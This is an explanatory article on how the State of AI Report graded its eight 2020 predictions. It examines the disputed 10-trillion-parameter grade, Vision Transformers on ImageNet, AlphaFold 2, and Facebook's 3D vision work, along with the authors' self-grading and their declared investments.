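# The State of AI Report's 2020 predictions for 2021 and how they were graded

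## The eight predictions and the grades they received

The State of AI Report is an annual survey of artificial intelligence that the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth started in 2018. Each edition is a long slide deck on research, talent, industry and politics. It ends with predictions for the coming year, which the next edition grades. The third edition, *State of AI Report* (2020), made eight predictions for the twelve months from 1 October 2020. The fourth, *State of AI Report* (2021), published on 12 October 2021, graded five of them Yes, one Sort of and two No.

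Benaich is the general partner of Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and life-science companies, and has a Cambridge doctorate in cancer research. Hogarth co-founded and ran the concert service Songkick, and by October 2020 he had made angel investments in more than sixty startups. Both therefore had a financial stake in the industry they were surveying. They described the 177-slide 2020 deck as a compilation of the most interesting things they had seen, and promised a review of the previous year's predictions "to keep us honest". They graded their own predictions. Benaich has since continued the series, and its ninth edition appeared in 2026.

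The first two predictions use some technical terms. A parameter is a number inside a model that training adjusts, and the parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. In attention, a neural network updates each part of its input with information from all the other parts, weighted by relevance. Convolution, the standard operation in computer vision before 2020, slides small filters over an image, so each step combines only neighbouring pixels. Attention had already become standard in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text.

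Several of the other predictions name companies. DeepMind is Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, and AlphaFold is its system for predicting protein shapes. Recursion and Exscientia use AI to look for new drugs. Arm is a British chip designer that NVIDIA, an American maker of AI chips, was trying to buy.

The table shows each prediction's 2020 wording, shortened in places, with its grade and the evidence. Both come from the scorecard, the slide on which Hogarth and Benaich reviewed the predictions in 2021.

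| | Prediction, October 2020 | Grade, October 2021 | Evidence on the scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The race for larger language models goes on and "we see the first 10 trillion parameter model" | Yes | Microsoft showed that it can train models of up to 32 trillion parameters, though it is unclear whether they would learn better than existing large models |
| 2 | Attention-based networks "move from NLP to computer vision" and achieve state-of-the-art results | Yes | Vision Transformers, which process images with attention, rank first on the ImageNet benchmark |
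| 3 | "A major corporate AI lab" closes because its parent company has changed strategy | Sort of | Alibaba's AI lab petered out in an internal reorganisation |
| 4 | In response to US military AI activity, a wave of Chinese and European defence-focused AI startups together raise over $100 million | No | Funding had not yet reached that level |
| 5 | A leading AI-first drug discovery startup, such as Recursion or Exscientia, "either IPOs or is acquired for over $1B" | Yes | Recursion listed on Nasdaq on 16 April 2021 and Exscientia on 1 October 2021 |
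| 6 | DeepMind goes beyond AlphaFold with "a major breakthrough in structural biology and drug discovery" | Yes | DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 |
| 7 | Facebook uses 3D computer vision to achieve "a major breakthrough in augmented and virtual reality" | No | Nothing major happened in 3D computer vision |
| 8 | "NVIDIA does not end up completing its acquisition of Arm" | Yes | The deal had missed its deadline and was still under investigation |

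Hogarth and Benaich changed the wording of some predictions when they copied them onto the scorecard. They dropped the phrase "a wave" from the defence prediction, along with the cause, American military activity. This made the prediction easier to satisfy, but they still graded it No. They dropped the two example companies from the drug discovery prediction, which made no difference because those were the two that went public. They also shortened the vision prediction, though they quoted it in full on a later slide. They added a condition only to the first prediction, changing "10 trillion parameter model" to "10 trillion parameter dense model". A dense model uses all its parameters on every input.

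### The score and the longer record

Five of the eight predictions (62.5%) received a Yes. If the one Sort of counts as half, the score is 5.5 out of 8, or 68.75%, which the State of AI Report website rounds to 69%. The website now uses the labels hit, partial and miss, and its count of five hits, one partial and two misses for the 2020 list matches the scorecard.

Through its 2026 edition, the State of AI Report had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The overall score was 48% counting only hits and 57% with half credit for partials. The 2020 list did better on both measures, and the other seven lists together scored 46% and 56%. With half credit, only the 2019 list (75%) scored higher than the 2020 list, and the 2018 (44%) and 2025 (45%) lists scored lowest.

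The 2019 results are only loosely comparable. That list held six predictions, of which Hogarth and Benaich graded four Yes, one Sort of and one No. The predictions also had longer to come true, about fifteen months between the 2019 edition's publication on 26 June 2019 and the grading on 1 October 2020. The one Sort of shows how Hogarth and Benaich used that grade. They had predicted a major quantum breakthrough at Google and five new startups in quantum machine learning. Google made the breakthrough, but they could name only four companies working explicitly in that field.

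The list is so short that changing one Yes from 2021 to a No would have lowered the half-credit score from 69% to 56%, roughly the long-run average. The score also depends on how partials are counted. For the 59 predictions made up to 2024, the accuracy page on the website gives 53% on hits and 59% with half credit, while the State of AI Report predictions index gives 66% "with partial credit" for the same number of forecasts. Counting all eight partials in full produces the 66% figure, and the same method would give the 2020 list 75%.

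The website also breaks down the results of the 2018 to 2024 lists by subject. Counting half credit, predictions about industry scored 75%, those about research 63%, and those about investment and geopolitics 38% each. The team thinks it forecasts technology and the companies building it better than it forecasts dealmakers and governments over twelve months. The 2020 list shows a slight tendency in the same direction. Three of its four predictions about research results earned a Yes, while the four about closures, funding and deals earned two Yes grades and one Sort of.

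Whether 69% is a good score depends on how hard the predictions were. The team argues on the website that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of its predictions are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. That may be true of many of them, but Hogarth and Benaich attached no probabilities to the 2020 list, so the hit rate alone isn't enough to judge how well they did. There is, however, an outside estimate for this list.

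### What outside forecasters expected

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast future events. Its question *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) drew 31 forecasters. Their median was 4.01, or about half of the eight predictions, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 3.02 to 4.95. The answer was 5, just above that range.

The question opened on 10 November 2020, almost six weeks after Hogarth and Benaich published their list, and closed on 31 December. DeepMind announced its protein-structure advance late in 2020, so anyone who forecast or updated near the close could already treat one prediction as a probable Yes. They might well have forecast a lower number on 1 October.

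The question also asked how many predictions the authors would judge true, not how many would come true. A forecaster who expected generous grading had reason to enter a higher number, even while doubting some of the events. The result of 5 is the number of Yes grades (the Sort of added nothing) and doesn't independently confirm that five of the events took place. The one-point gap between the median and the result could mean that more of the predictions came true than forecasters expected, or that the grading was more generous than they expected.

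### Grading rules and declared interests

According to the State of AI Report website, every prediction should include a named event, a threshold and a deadline so that it can be checked within about a year. The report publishes a one-line justification with each grade, and never edits a prediction's wording after publication or quietly revises a verdict. A partial means that a prediction was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of the event or the company involved. Because the report grades its own predictions, it advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

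Some of the 2020 predictions fit these rules better than others. Anyone could check the ones that include a number or a named deal. Three depend on what counts as "major": a major corporate lab, a major breakthrough for DeepMind and a major breakthrough for Facebook. Hogarth and Benaich graded these Sort of, Yes and No, but the 2020 wording doesn't define the boundaries between those grades. The advice about partials is sound, but it applies to only one grade on this list, worth half a point, while a generous Yes is worth a full point.

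Some of the justifications for the grades have changed since 2021, though the grades themselves have not. On the 2021 scorecard, the evidence for the Arm prediction was a missed deadline and an open investigation. The State of AI Report index now cites the abandonment of the deal in February 2022, four months after the grading. A reader who sees only the index could think the Yes was originally based on that later event.

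Outside opinion of the self-grading has been favourable, at least for later lists. Benaich reported in Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) that the team had scored five out of ten on its 2024 predictions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), called that "tough but fair" and quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who thought the team could have claimed seven or eight without objection. Mowshowitz listed the other five grades as No, while the website now counts two partials and three misses for that year. The difference may come from his summary or from a later change of label. Praise in 2025 for strict grading is weak evidence about the grades Hogarth and Benaich gave four years earlier.

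At the end of the 2020 deck, Hogarth and Benaich declared conflicts of interest and listed the companies concerned, but not the size of any holding. The most relevant is Graphcore, a British AI chip designer that competes with NVIDIA, in which Benaich and Air Street Capital held shares. In the same deck, Hermann Hauser, who had helped spin Arm out of its parent company in 1990, argued that a sale to NVIDIA would destroy Arm's neutrality and hurt the European licensees that compete with NVIDIA. An investor in Graphcore therefore had a reason to want the sale to fail, which was the eighth prediction. The holding probably had little effect on the grade, because the state of the deal was public knowledge, but it could more easily have influenced the decision to make a prediction about the deal.

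Other investments were less directly related to the predictions. Both authors had invested in LabGenius, and Hogarth had also invested in PostEra. Both startups apply AI to drug discovery, and a billion-dollar IPO in that field would have helped their value. Neither author declared a stake in Recursion or Exscientia. Air Street Capital also held shares in Niantic, which makes augmented-reality games, and the Facebook prediction was in the same area.

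There is little independent commentary on the 2021 grades. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, assessed two of them in *What's big in A.I. this year* (2021), published the day the report came out. Kahn judged the authors "right twice over" on drug discovery, since two companies had gone public and the prediction required only one. On Arm, Kahn called them only "half-right", because the deal had stalled but had not been called off. This test was stricter than the original, because Kahn paraphrased the prediction as saying that regulators would block the takeover, while the 2020 wording required only that NVIDIA fail to complete it. Still, "does not end up completing" most naturally refers to a final outcome, and in October 2021 there was none yet.

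VentureBeat's *State of AI Report tracks critical infrastructure transformers* counts the vision prediction as fulfilled and credits Google's Vision Transformer. It says the largest language model built up to then, the Chinese system Wudao, had 1.75 trillion parameters, but does not comment on the Yes grade given to the prediction of a 10-trillion-parameter model.

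## The 10-trillion-parameter model, graded as a hit

Hogarth and Benaich graded their first prediction, a 10-trillion-parameter model, as a Yes because Microsoft had shown it could train models of up to 32 trillion parameters. The dispute is over whether being able to train a model of that size fulfills the prediction.

The website now shows the original wording again, without the word "dense" that the authors added on the scorecard. Its one-line justification, in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), still rests on Microsoft's demonstration but leaves out the scorecard's caveat about how well such models would learn. It also describes the evidence more strongly, with "demonstrated training" in place of the scorecard's "can train".

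### What the prediction required

The largest model on the 2020 deck's chart of language models was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and the deck also cited a Google translation model with 600 billion. Reaching ten trillion within a year meant building a model about 57 times the size of GPT-3, or about 17 times the size of Google's. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021), by Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, reports that the largest dense models had grown roughly a thousandfold in three years, which works out at tenfold a year. At that pace, growing from GPT-3's size to ten trillion parameters would have taken about 21 months.

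Hogarth and Benaich gave a rule of thumb of about $1 per 1,000 parameters, which would put a 10-trillion-parameter model at $10 billion. The rule overestimates the cost of GPT-3; they said experts put its training budget at about $10 million. Scaling that budget in proportion to model size, with the same amount of training text, still gives about $570 million.

Google's 600-billion-parameter translation model was a mixture-of-experts model. In this design, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. Developers can therefore add experts, and so parameters, with little extra computation per token. The 2020 deck describes the Google model as using "conditional computation", the general term for this approach. So Hogarth and Benaich were already counting such models when they made the prediction,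 and its original wording doesn't exclude them.

### How Microsoft fitted 32 trillion parameters onto 512 GPUs

ZeRO-Infinity is software for training models that are too large to fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train them. During training, each parameter takes up about 20 bytes. Two bytes hold the parameter itself and two hold its gradient, the number that indicates how to adjust it. The other 16 hold higher-precision copies of both, plus two running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of each adjustment. Ten trillion parameters therefore need about 200 terabytes.

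Microsoft's researchers used up to 32 machines, each with 16 NVIDIA V100 GPUs. The 512 GPUs had about 16 terabytes of memory between them, enough for some 0.8 trillion parameters. But each machine also had 1.5 terabytes of ordinary (CPU) memory and 20 terabytes of usable fast disk, according to Microsoft's *ZeRO-Infinity and DeepSpeed*. The software uses all three:

1. It divides the parameters, gradients and training data for each parameter among the GPUs, so that no two hold the same share. In older methods, every GPU kept a full copy.
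2. It moves these shares to CPU memory or disk when the GPUs don't need them.
3. Just before the GPUs compute a layer, it fetches that layer's parameters, and it discards them from GPU memory straight afterwards. Each GPU later updates only its own share.
4. It saves the model's intermediate results only at intervals, in CPU memory if necessary, and recomputes the rest when they are needed.
5. If a single layer is too large for one GPU, it cuts the layer into pieces and computes them one after another.

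Thirty-two machines with 20 terabytes of disk each have 640 terabytes in total, which is room for exactly 32 trillion parameters at 20 bytes per parameter, so the headline number is close to a measure of disk space. Microsoft says the number comes from measured runs, and that the larger sizes on the same chart, for 64 and 128 machines, are projections. The speed tests covered models from 400 billion to 20 trillion parameters, and each GPU sustained between 37 and 50 trillion operations per second. That is about as fast as the best earlier method, which could fit only 650 billion parameters on the same hardware.

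This was an engineering advance, but the experiments measured memory and speed. Rajbhandari and colleagues reported no loss or accuracy for any of the multi-trillion-parameter models, so there is no evidence that any of them learned anything useful. The scorecard's caveat, that it was unclear whether such models could learn better representations, is therefore too weak, because it reads as though finished models existed and only their quality was in doubt.

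### How long a full training run would have taken

A rough calculation shows how far these tests were from a trained model. For each token, a dense model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and four more to work out the gradients. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. For ten trillion parameters and the same amount of text, the total is

6 × 10¹³ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

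Rajbhandari and colleagues measured 43 trillion operations per second on each GPU with a ten-trillion-parameter model, or about 22 petaflops (22 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) across all 512. At that speed, the run would have taken about 26 years. At Microsoft's headline speed of 25 petaflops, it would have taken 23. Both estimates leave out the recomputation in step 4, which adds about two operations per parameter for each token. If the measured speed includes that extra work, the first estimate rises to nearly 35 years.

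Finishing training in twelve months would have taken about 13,000 V100s running at the same efficiency. A company with enough money might have managed that, but the published tests used 512. Rajbhandari and colleagues acknowledged that training models of this size in a reasonable time would require far more computing power.

Microsoft had also announced this kind of capability in September 2020, three weeks before the prediction, when its *DeepSpeed* presented a method for training models with a trillion parameters. Hogarth and Benaich did not count that as a trillion-parameter model, since the chart in their 2020 deck stopped at GPT-3. By the standard they applied a year later, the largest model when they made the prediction would have had a trillion parameters.

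### What the largest trained models were

The 2021 deck contains evidence against the grade. Forty-one slides after the scorecard, Hogarth and Benaich describe Wu Dao, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as the largest language model in any language, with 1.75 trillion parameters. That description would be wrong if Microsoft's 32-trillion-parameter runs had produced a language model. Wu Dao was a mixture-of-experts model, so it didn't count towards the reworded prediction. The largest dense language model on the same slide is HyperCLOVA, from the Korean company Naver, with 204 billion parameters, or 2% of the target.

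Microsoft did not claim the record either. On 11 October 2021, the day before the scorecard came out, Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2021) announced a 530-billion-parameter model built with NVIDIA, about a nineteenth the size of a ten-trillion-parameter one. Microsoft called it the largest "monolithic" language model trained to date, which in effect meant the largest dense one. NVIDIA, which posted the announcement under the same title on its own site, put the training text at 270 billion tokens. The model went through a complete training run, unlike those in the 32-trillion-parameter tests.

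Journalists also counted trained models. In an article on "brain-scale" AI after that announcement, The Decoder listed the largest models as the 530-billion-parameter one, Google's Switch Transformer with 1.6 trillion parameters and Wu Dao with 1.75 trillion.

### Alibaba's 10-trillion-parameter model

A better candidate than Microsoft's tests appeared in early October 2021, a few days after the prediction window closed. *M6-10T* (2021) describes a ten-trillion-parameter model that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 512 V100 GPUs in about ten days. The scorecard doesn't mention it, and the 2021 deck lists only an earlier, 100-billion-parameter version of M6.

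M6-10T is a mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers of 10,240 experts each. Every expert has about 20 million parameters, for a total of about ten trillion. The researchers divided the experts in each layer into 80 groups, and the model routes each token to one expert in each group. A token therefore passes through fewer than 1% of the experts. Those experts have about 79 billion parameters in total, less than half the number GPT-3 uses for every token.

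The researchers saved more time by training in two stages. In the first, all 48 layers shared one set of weights, so the model had only about 210 billion distinct parameters. In the second, each layer received its own copy of the weights, which could then change independently. A training step took 14 seconds in the first stage and about 180 in the second, when the software had to keep moving parameters between GPU and CPU memory. If the 15,000-step run lasted ten days, these timings imply that about 11,000 steps used shared weights and only about 4,000 trained ten trillion separate parameters.

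The results were limited too. On Alibaba's own training corpus, M6-10T predicted the data better than a one-trillion-parameter predecessor that had seen the same number of examples. The researchers also reported results on two public benchmarks, one for language modelling and one for summarisation, but only for a version with 1.4 billion parameters. They left open whether the full model's size would help on practical tasks. Alibaba was more confident in its public announcement. Pandaily's *Alibaba DAMO Academy Creates World’s Largest AI Pre-Training Model* reports that the company called the model "usable" and says that M6 was already used in more than 40 applications, though it doesn't say how many of them used the 10-trillion-parameter version.

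M6-10T qualifies as a language model as Hogarth and Benaich use the term. They called Wu Dao a language model, and it handles both images and text, as M6 does. A stricter definition might exclude models that handle images.

| System | Parameters | Design | Made public | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeRO-Infinity test models (Microsoft) | up to 32 trillion | dense | April 2021 | tests of memory and speed |
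| HyperCLOVA (Naver) | 204 billion | dense | May 2021 | full run |
| Wu Dao 2.0 (Beijing Academy of AI) | 1.75 trillion | mixture-of-experts | June 2021 | full run |
| M6-10T (Alibaba) | 10 trillion | mixture-of-experts | early October 2021, after the window | about ten days |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and NVIDIA) | 530 billion | dense | 11 October 2021, after the window | 270 billion tokens |

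### The prediction under each wording

The prediction failed under the altered wording. The largest dense language model announced by the day of the scorecard had one-nineteenth of the required 10 trillion parameters, and it came after the prediction window had closed.

The original wording makes it a much closer call. M6-10T had the right number of parameters, and the prediction set no standard for how well the model should work or how long its training should last. Alibaba must have done most of the training before 1 October, because the ten-day run and a three-day comparison run both came before the paper. But the prediction was that "we see" such a model, and the public did not see this one until days after the window had closed. On a strict reading, the grade should be "No". "Sort of" would have been fair, since the prediction was right in direction and missed only its deadline. A grader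 who treated publication of the 2021 report as the deadline could have given a "Yes".

Hogarth and Benaich could also defend the Yes on the evidence they chose. A model is a set of parameters and a way of computing with them, and Microsoft's machines held more than ten trillion parameters and ran training computations on them. The tests took place within the window, and the model was dense, a harder condition that Hogarth and Benaich had added themselves. They also stated the main weakness of the evidence next to the grade.

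This defence works only if "model" includes a network that nobody has trained to do anything. The full prediction began with "the race to build larger language models", and the models in that race, such as GPT-3, could write or translate text. Adding "dense" also made the grade harder to justify, because without that word the State of AI Report could have cited M6-10T and argued about a few days' delay.

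### Why the race stopped being about size

In March 2022, within six months of the scorecard, DeepMind researchers showed that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used about the same amount of computation, as well as GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. The researchers concluded that developers with more computing power should increase model size and training text in equal proportion, which in practice meant about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a dense ten-trillion-parameter model would need 200 trillion tokens, and Microsoft's 512 GPUs would take more than 17,000 years to process them.

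Benaich's 2022 list accordingly predicted that a leading language model would train on ten times as much data as Chinchilla, "proving data-set scaling vs. parameter scaling". The State of AI Report counts this as a hit because GPT-4 reportedly used about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI has not confirmed that figure, which is 9.3 times Chinchilla's total, slightly short of the predicted tenfold increase.

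Parameter counts also became harder to find. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's in 2023, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave none for the leading closed models they released in 2025. Most of the counts published that year came from developers who release their models' weights, and the largest of these models were mixtures of experts. In April 2025 Meta described Llama 4 Behemoth, then still in training, as having nearly two trillion parameters and using 288 billion of them per token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has one trillion and uses 32 billion per token. None of the nine forecasts in the 2026 State of AI Report mentions a parameter count.

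## Predictions judged on research results in vision, protein structure and augmented reality

Three of the eight predictions were about research advances other than model size: attention in computer vision, DeepMind's work in biology and Facebook's work in 3D vision. Anyone can check the attention prediction against a public benchmark. DeepMind's system competed in a blind contest that did not cover drug discovery. The Facebook prediction had no agreed test.

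### How a Vision Transformer works

The benchmark for vision is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. Researchers compare models by top-1 accuracy, the share of test images that a model puts in the right category on its first guess. Convolutional networks led on this measure until October 2020, when *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the Vision Transformer (ViT). ViT applies a transformer, the attention-based design behind GPT-3, directly to images.

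The cost of attention grows with the square of the number of parts it compares. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, or about 2.5 billion pairs. Earlier researchers had kept the cost down by comparing each pixel only with its neighbours or by lowering the resolution. Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead cut the image into square patches and treated each patch like a word. An image of height H and width W contains HW/P² patches of side P, so with 16-pixel patches the number is

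N = (224 × 224) / 16² = 196.

That leaves only 38,416 pairs. The model then works as follows:

1. It lists the colour values in each patch. With three values per pixel, a patch gives 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.
2. It multiplies this list by a matrix of learned parameters to get a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length), and adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position.
3. It puts one extra vector at the front of the sequence to gather information for the final answer.
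4. It passes all 197 vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates every vector with information from the others, and a small network then processes each vector separately.
5. It chooses a category from the final state of the extra vector.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CoAtNet*, give a simplified formula for the attention step:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xᵢ·xₖ).

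Here xⱼ is the vector for patch j, and yᵢ is the updated vector for patch i. The weight Aᵢⱼ is larger when the vectors for patches i and j are more alike, and the division makes the weights for each patch add up to 1. In a convolution, the sum covers only the neighbours of i, and each weight depends on the neighbour's position, not on what the image shows there.

A convolutional network has built-in, useful assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn both from examples, which takes a lot of data. According to Google Research's *Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale*, the best ViT trained on ImageNet alone reached 77.9% accuracy, against 85.8% for the best convolutional network. ViT took the lead only when the researchers first trained it on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 303 million labelled images.

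### The ImageNet record during the prediction window

When the window opened, a convolutional network held the record at 88.5%. The first public version of the ViT paper fell short of this, with a best result of 88.36% according to Analytics India Magazine. In the version of 22 October 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported 88.55%. That lead of 0.05 percentage points was about the size of the variation between their training runs. The saving in computation was more impressive, since the model needed about a fifth of the chip time used by a leading convolutional network.

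A convolutional network then regained the record with 90.2%, reported in a later version of *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020). It had learned partly from labels guessed by a second network. In June 2021, *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) reported 90.45% for a ViT with nearly two billion parameters. The same month, Dai and colleagues reported 89.77% for CoAtNet, which combines convolution with attention. They raised that to 90.88% in September with a larger model and more data.

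| Made public | Model | Main operation | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| before October 2020 | best convolutional network | convolution | 88.5% |
| early October 2020 | ViT, conference submission | attention | 88.36% |
| 22 October 2020 | ViT, revised paper | attention | 88.55% |
| between the two ViT papers | Meta Pseudo Labels | convolution | 90.2% |
| June 2021 | scaled-up ViT | attention | 90.45% |
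| September 2021 | CoAtNet | both | 90.88% |

The evidence on the scorecard was out of date. Hogarth and Benaich wrote on slide 9 that Vision Transformers (ViT) ranked first on ImageNet, but on slide 11 they reported that CoAtNet had "dethroned" ViT.

The mistake doesn't change the grade. Hogarth and Benaich had predicted that attention-based networks would reach the best results, not that convolution would disappear. A pure ViT held the record for about three months of the window, which was enough to meet the prediction. CoAtNet also supports the prediction, because a single attention stage accounts for most of the parameters and computation in its basic version. Dai and colleagues compared five designs of similar size, from all convolution to a ViT-like model. They chose one with convolution in the early stages, where it handles local detail with little computation, and attention in the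 later ones.

It is less certain that attention itself produced the record. Zhai and colleagues trained on up to three billion images, while the 90.2% convolutional network had used 300 million unlabelled ones. They found that moving from JFT-300M to the larger collection raised ImageNet accuracy by about one percentage point even without a bigger model, which is about four times the ViT's lead over the convolutional network. On ImageNet ReaL, which uses cleaned-up labels for the test images, the convolutional network was still ahead, 91.02% to 90.81%. These comparisons weaken the case that attention was the better method, but the prediction was only about results.

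Hogarth and Benaich supported the grade by citing ImageNet results as well as transformers that performed well at outlining objects (Segmenter) and detecting them (Swin Transformer).

### How bold the vision prediction was

Researchers were already using attention in computer vision when Hogarth and Benaich made the prediction, and their 2020 deck covered two examples. One was DETR, Facebook's object detector, which uses a convolutional network to extract features from an image and a transformer to relate them. Hogarth and Benaich said it matched the best detectors with half the computation. The other was a version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, that completed images one pixel at a time. Hogarth and Benaich described the transformer as potentially a new type of layer, "more powerful than convolutions".

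Neither example had already fulfilled the prediction. In the same deck, Hogarth and Benaich credited the best result on a standard detection benchmark to EfficientDet, a convolutional model. OpenAI's pixel model reached at most 72% on ImageNet, more than 16 points below the record. The trend was already visible, but the prediction still required an attention-based network to overtake convolutional models within a year.

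The paper appeared at almost the same time as the predictions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had submitted it anonymously to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR's *Call For Papers* set deadlines of 28 September 2020 for abstracts and 2 October for full papers, the day after Hogarth and Benaich published their predictions. The paper was public by 4 October, the date Let's Play Index's *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* gives for a YouTube video explaining it. Four days later, Synced's *Farewell Convolutions* (2020) reported researchers' excitement. The paper was posted on the preprint server arXiv on 22 October.

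The prediction therefore probably did come before the Vision Transformer paper, as *The Calls We Got Right* claims on the State of AI Report website, though only by days. The margin depends on when the conference site made the submission visible. ICLR let its area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, browse abstracts from 29 September, so some people may have heard of the work earlier, but there is no evidence that Hogarth or Benaich did.

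The short gap makes the prediction less far-sighted than it might look, because the experiments behind it were already complete, but it was still a good reading of where the field was going. The website now says it was probably the report's best prediction, judged by its consequences, but describes it as a forecast that attention would "take over computer vision", which is broader than the original wording.

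### Convolution and attention since 2021

Convolutional networks remained competitive. In January 2022, researchers at Meta (formerly Facebook) and the University of California, Berkeley, presented ConvNeXt, an older convolutional network updated step by step with training methods and design choices from Vision Transformers. It reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet and beat Swin Transformer at detecting and outlining objects, without using attention.

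Google researchers kept enlarging ViT. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues trained a model more than five times the size of the previous largest dense version, and its performance improved with scale (*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, 2023). But in October 2023 DeepMind researchers trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and reached 90.4%, almost exactly matching the ViT record of June 2021 with a comparable amount of computation. Another large comparison that month found that convolutional networks trained on large labelled datasets still did best on most of the tasks tested. Both results suggest that data and computation had mattered more than the choice between convolution and attention.

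Developers of large vision models mostly chose attention. Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, is a ViT with about seven billion parameters trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images, although Meta also released smaller ConvNeXt versions. Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025, uses a ViT and a DETR-based detector to find and outline every object that matches a short description.

ViT has also largely overcome its early weakness with small datasets. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% accuracy for a model trained only on ImageNet, against 85.5% for convolutional networks of comparable size and compute. The first ViT trailed them by almost eight points when it was also trained only on ImageNet. But 86.0% is no higher than the figure Dai and colleagues reported in 2021 for both CoAtNet and the best convolutional network trained without extra data.

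### AlphaFold 2 and the DeepMind prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. CASP, a contest held every two years, tests whether software can predict the shape from the amino acid sequence. The organisers choose proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so the competitors cannot look up the answers.

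DeepMind won the 2018 contest with the first AlphaFold and entered AlphaFold 2 in 2020. On 30 November 2020 the organisers of the fourteenth contest, CASP14, announced that AlphaFold 2 had scored a median of 92.4 out of 100. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts in the right place, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. DeepMind's researchers later reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) along the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

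AlphaFold 2 was more accurate than the first AlphaFold and had a new design. The first version used convolution to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids, then built a structure from them. Hogarth and Benaich explain in the 2021 deck that AlphaFold 2 starts from a graph that links nearby amino acids. An attention-based model repeatedly refines the graph using related protein sequences and produces the three-dimensional coordinates. Half a year after the contest, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington nearly matched its accuracy with similar ideas, before seeing DeepMind's detailed method.

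This was a major breakthrough in structural biology. Whether it was "beyond AlphaFold", as the prediction required, depends on what the name meant in October 2020. AlphaFold 2 qualifies if the name meant the system that won in 2018, but not if it meant DeepMind's whole protein-structure project. The first meaning is more natural because the 2018 system was the one people knew, and AlphaFold 2 was redesigned so extensively that it is reasonable to treat it as a separate advance.

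The "and drug discovery" part of the prediction is harder to satisfy. In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and a database of more than 350,000 predicted structures, including those of nearly all human proteins. Drug researchers could use them to study possible targets. But AlphaFold 2 did not predict how a drug molecule would bind to a protein, and DeepMind announced no drug candidate during the prediction period. Hogarth and Benaich mention no drug on their slides about it.

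A "Yes" is fair if "structural biology and drug discovery" means one broad field. If the phrase sets two conditions, DeepMind met only one, and "Sort of" would have been a better grade. The prediction was also less risky than the result might suggest, because DeepMind had already finished the decisive work. Teams had submitted their CASP14 entries between May and August 2020, before the prediction, although the organisers kept the results confidential.

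DeepMind expanded the database to more than 200 million structures in 2022, and in 2024 AlphaFold 3 added predictions of how proteins bind to drug-like molecules. That year Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker. In November 2021, Alphabet created a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, from DeepMind's work. The company had not begun a clinical trial by January 2026, when Hassabis said he expected the first by the end of the year.

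### Facebook and 3D computer vision

Three-dimensional computer vision reconstructs the shape and position of objects from images or depth measurements. Augmented reality needs it to place virtual objects convincingly in a real room, and virtual reality can use it to create lifelike copies of people and places. Facebook, which owned the headset maker Oculus, was working on both. Hogarth and Benaich did not specify a benchmark, product or outside judge for deciding which result counted as major.

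Facebook published a good deal of relevant work during the window. In March 2021, its researchers presented Mixture of Volumetric Primitives, a method for real-time display of moving 3D scenes, including realistic human heads. The same month, a team including Facebook researchers showed how to store a ten-second scene filmed by 18 cameras in a 28-megabyte model and replay it from new viewpoints. In September, Facebook published Common Objects in 3D, a dataset of almost 19,000 videos of everyday objects, and 3DETR, which extended the ideas behind DETR to 3D scans. 3DETR beat VoteNet, an established detector, by 9.5% on a standard test, though other methods scored higher.

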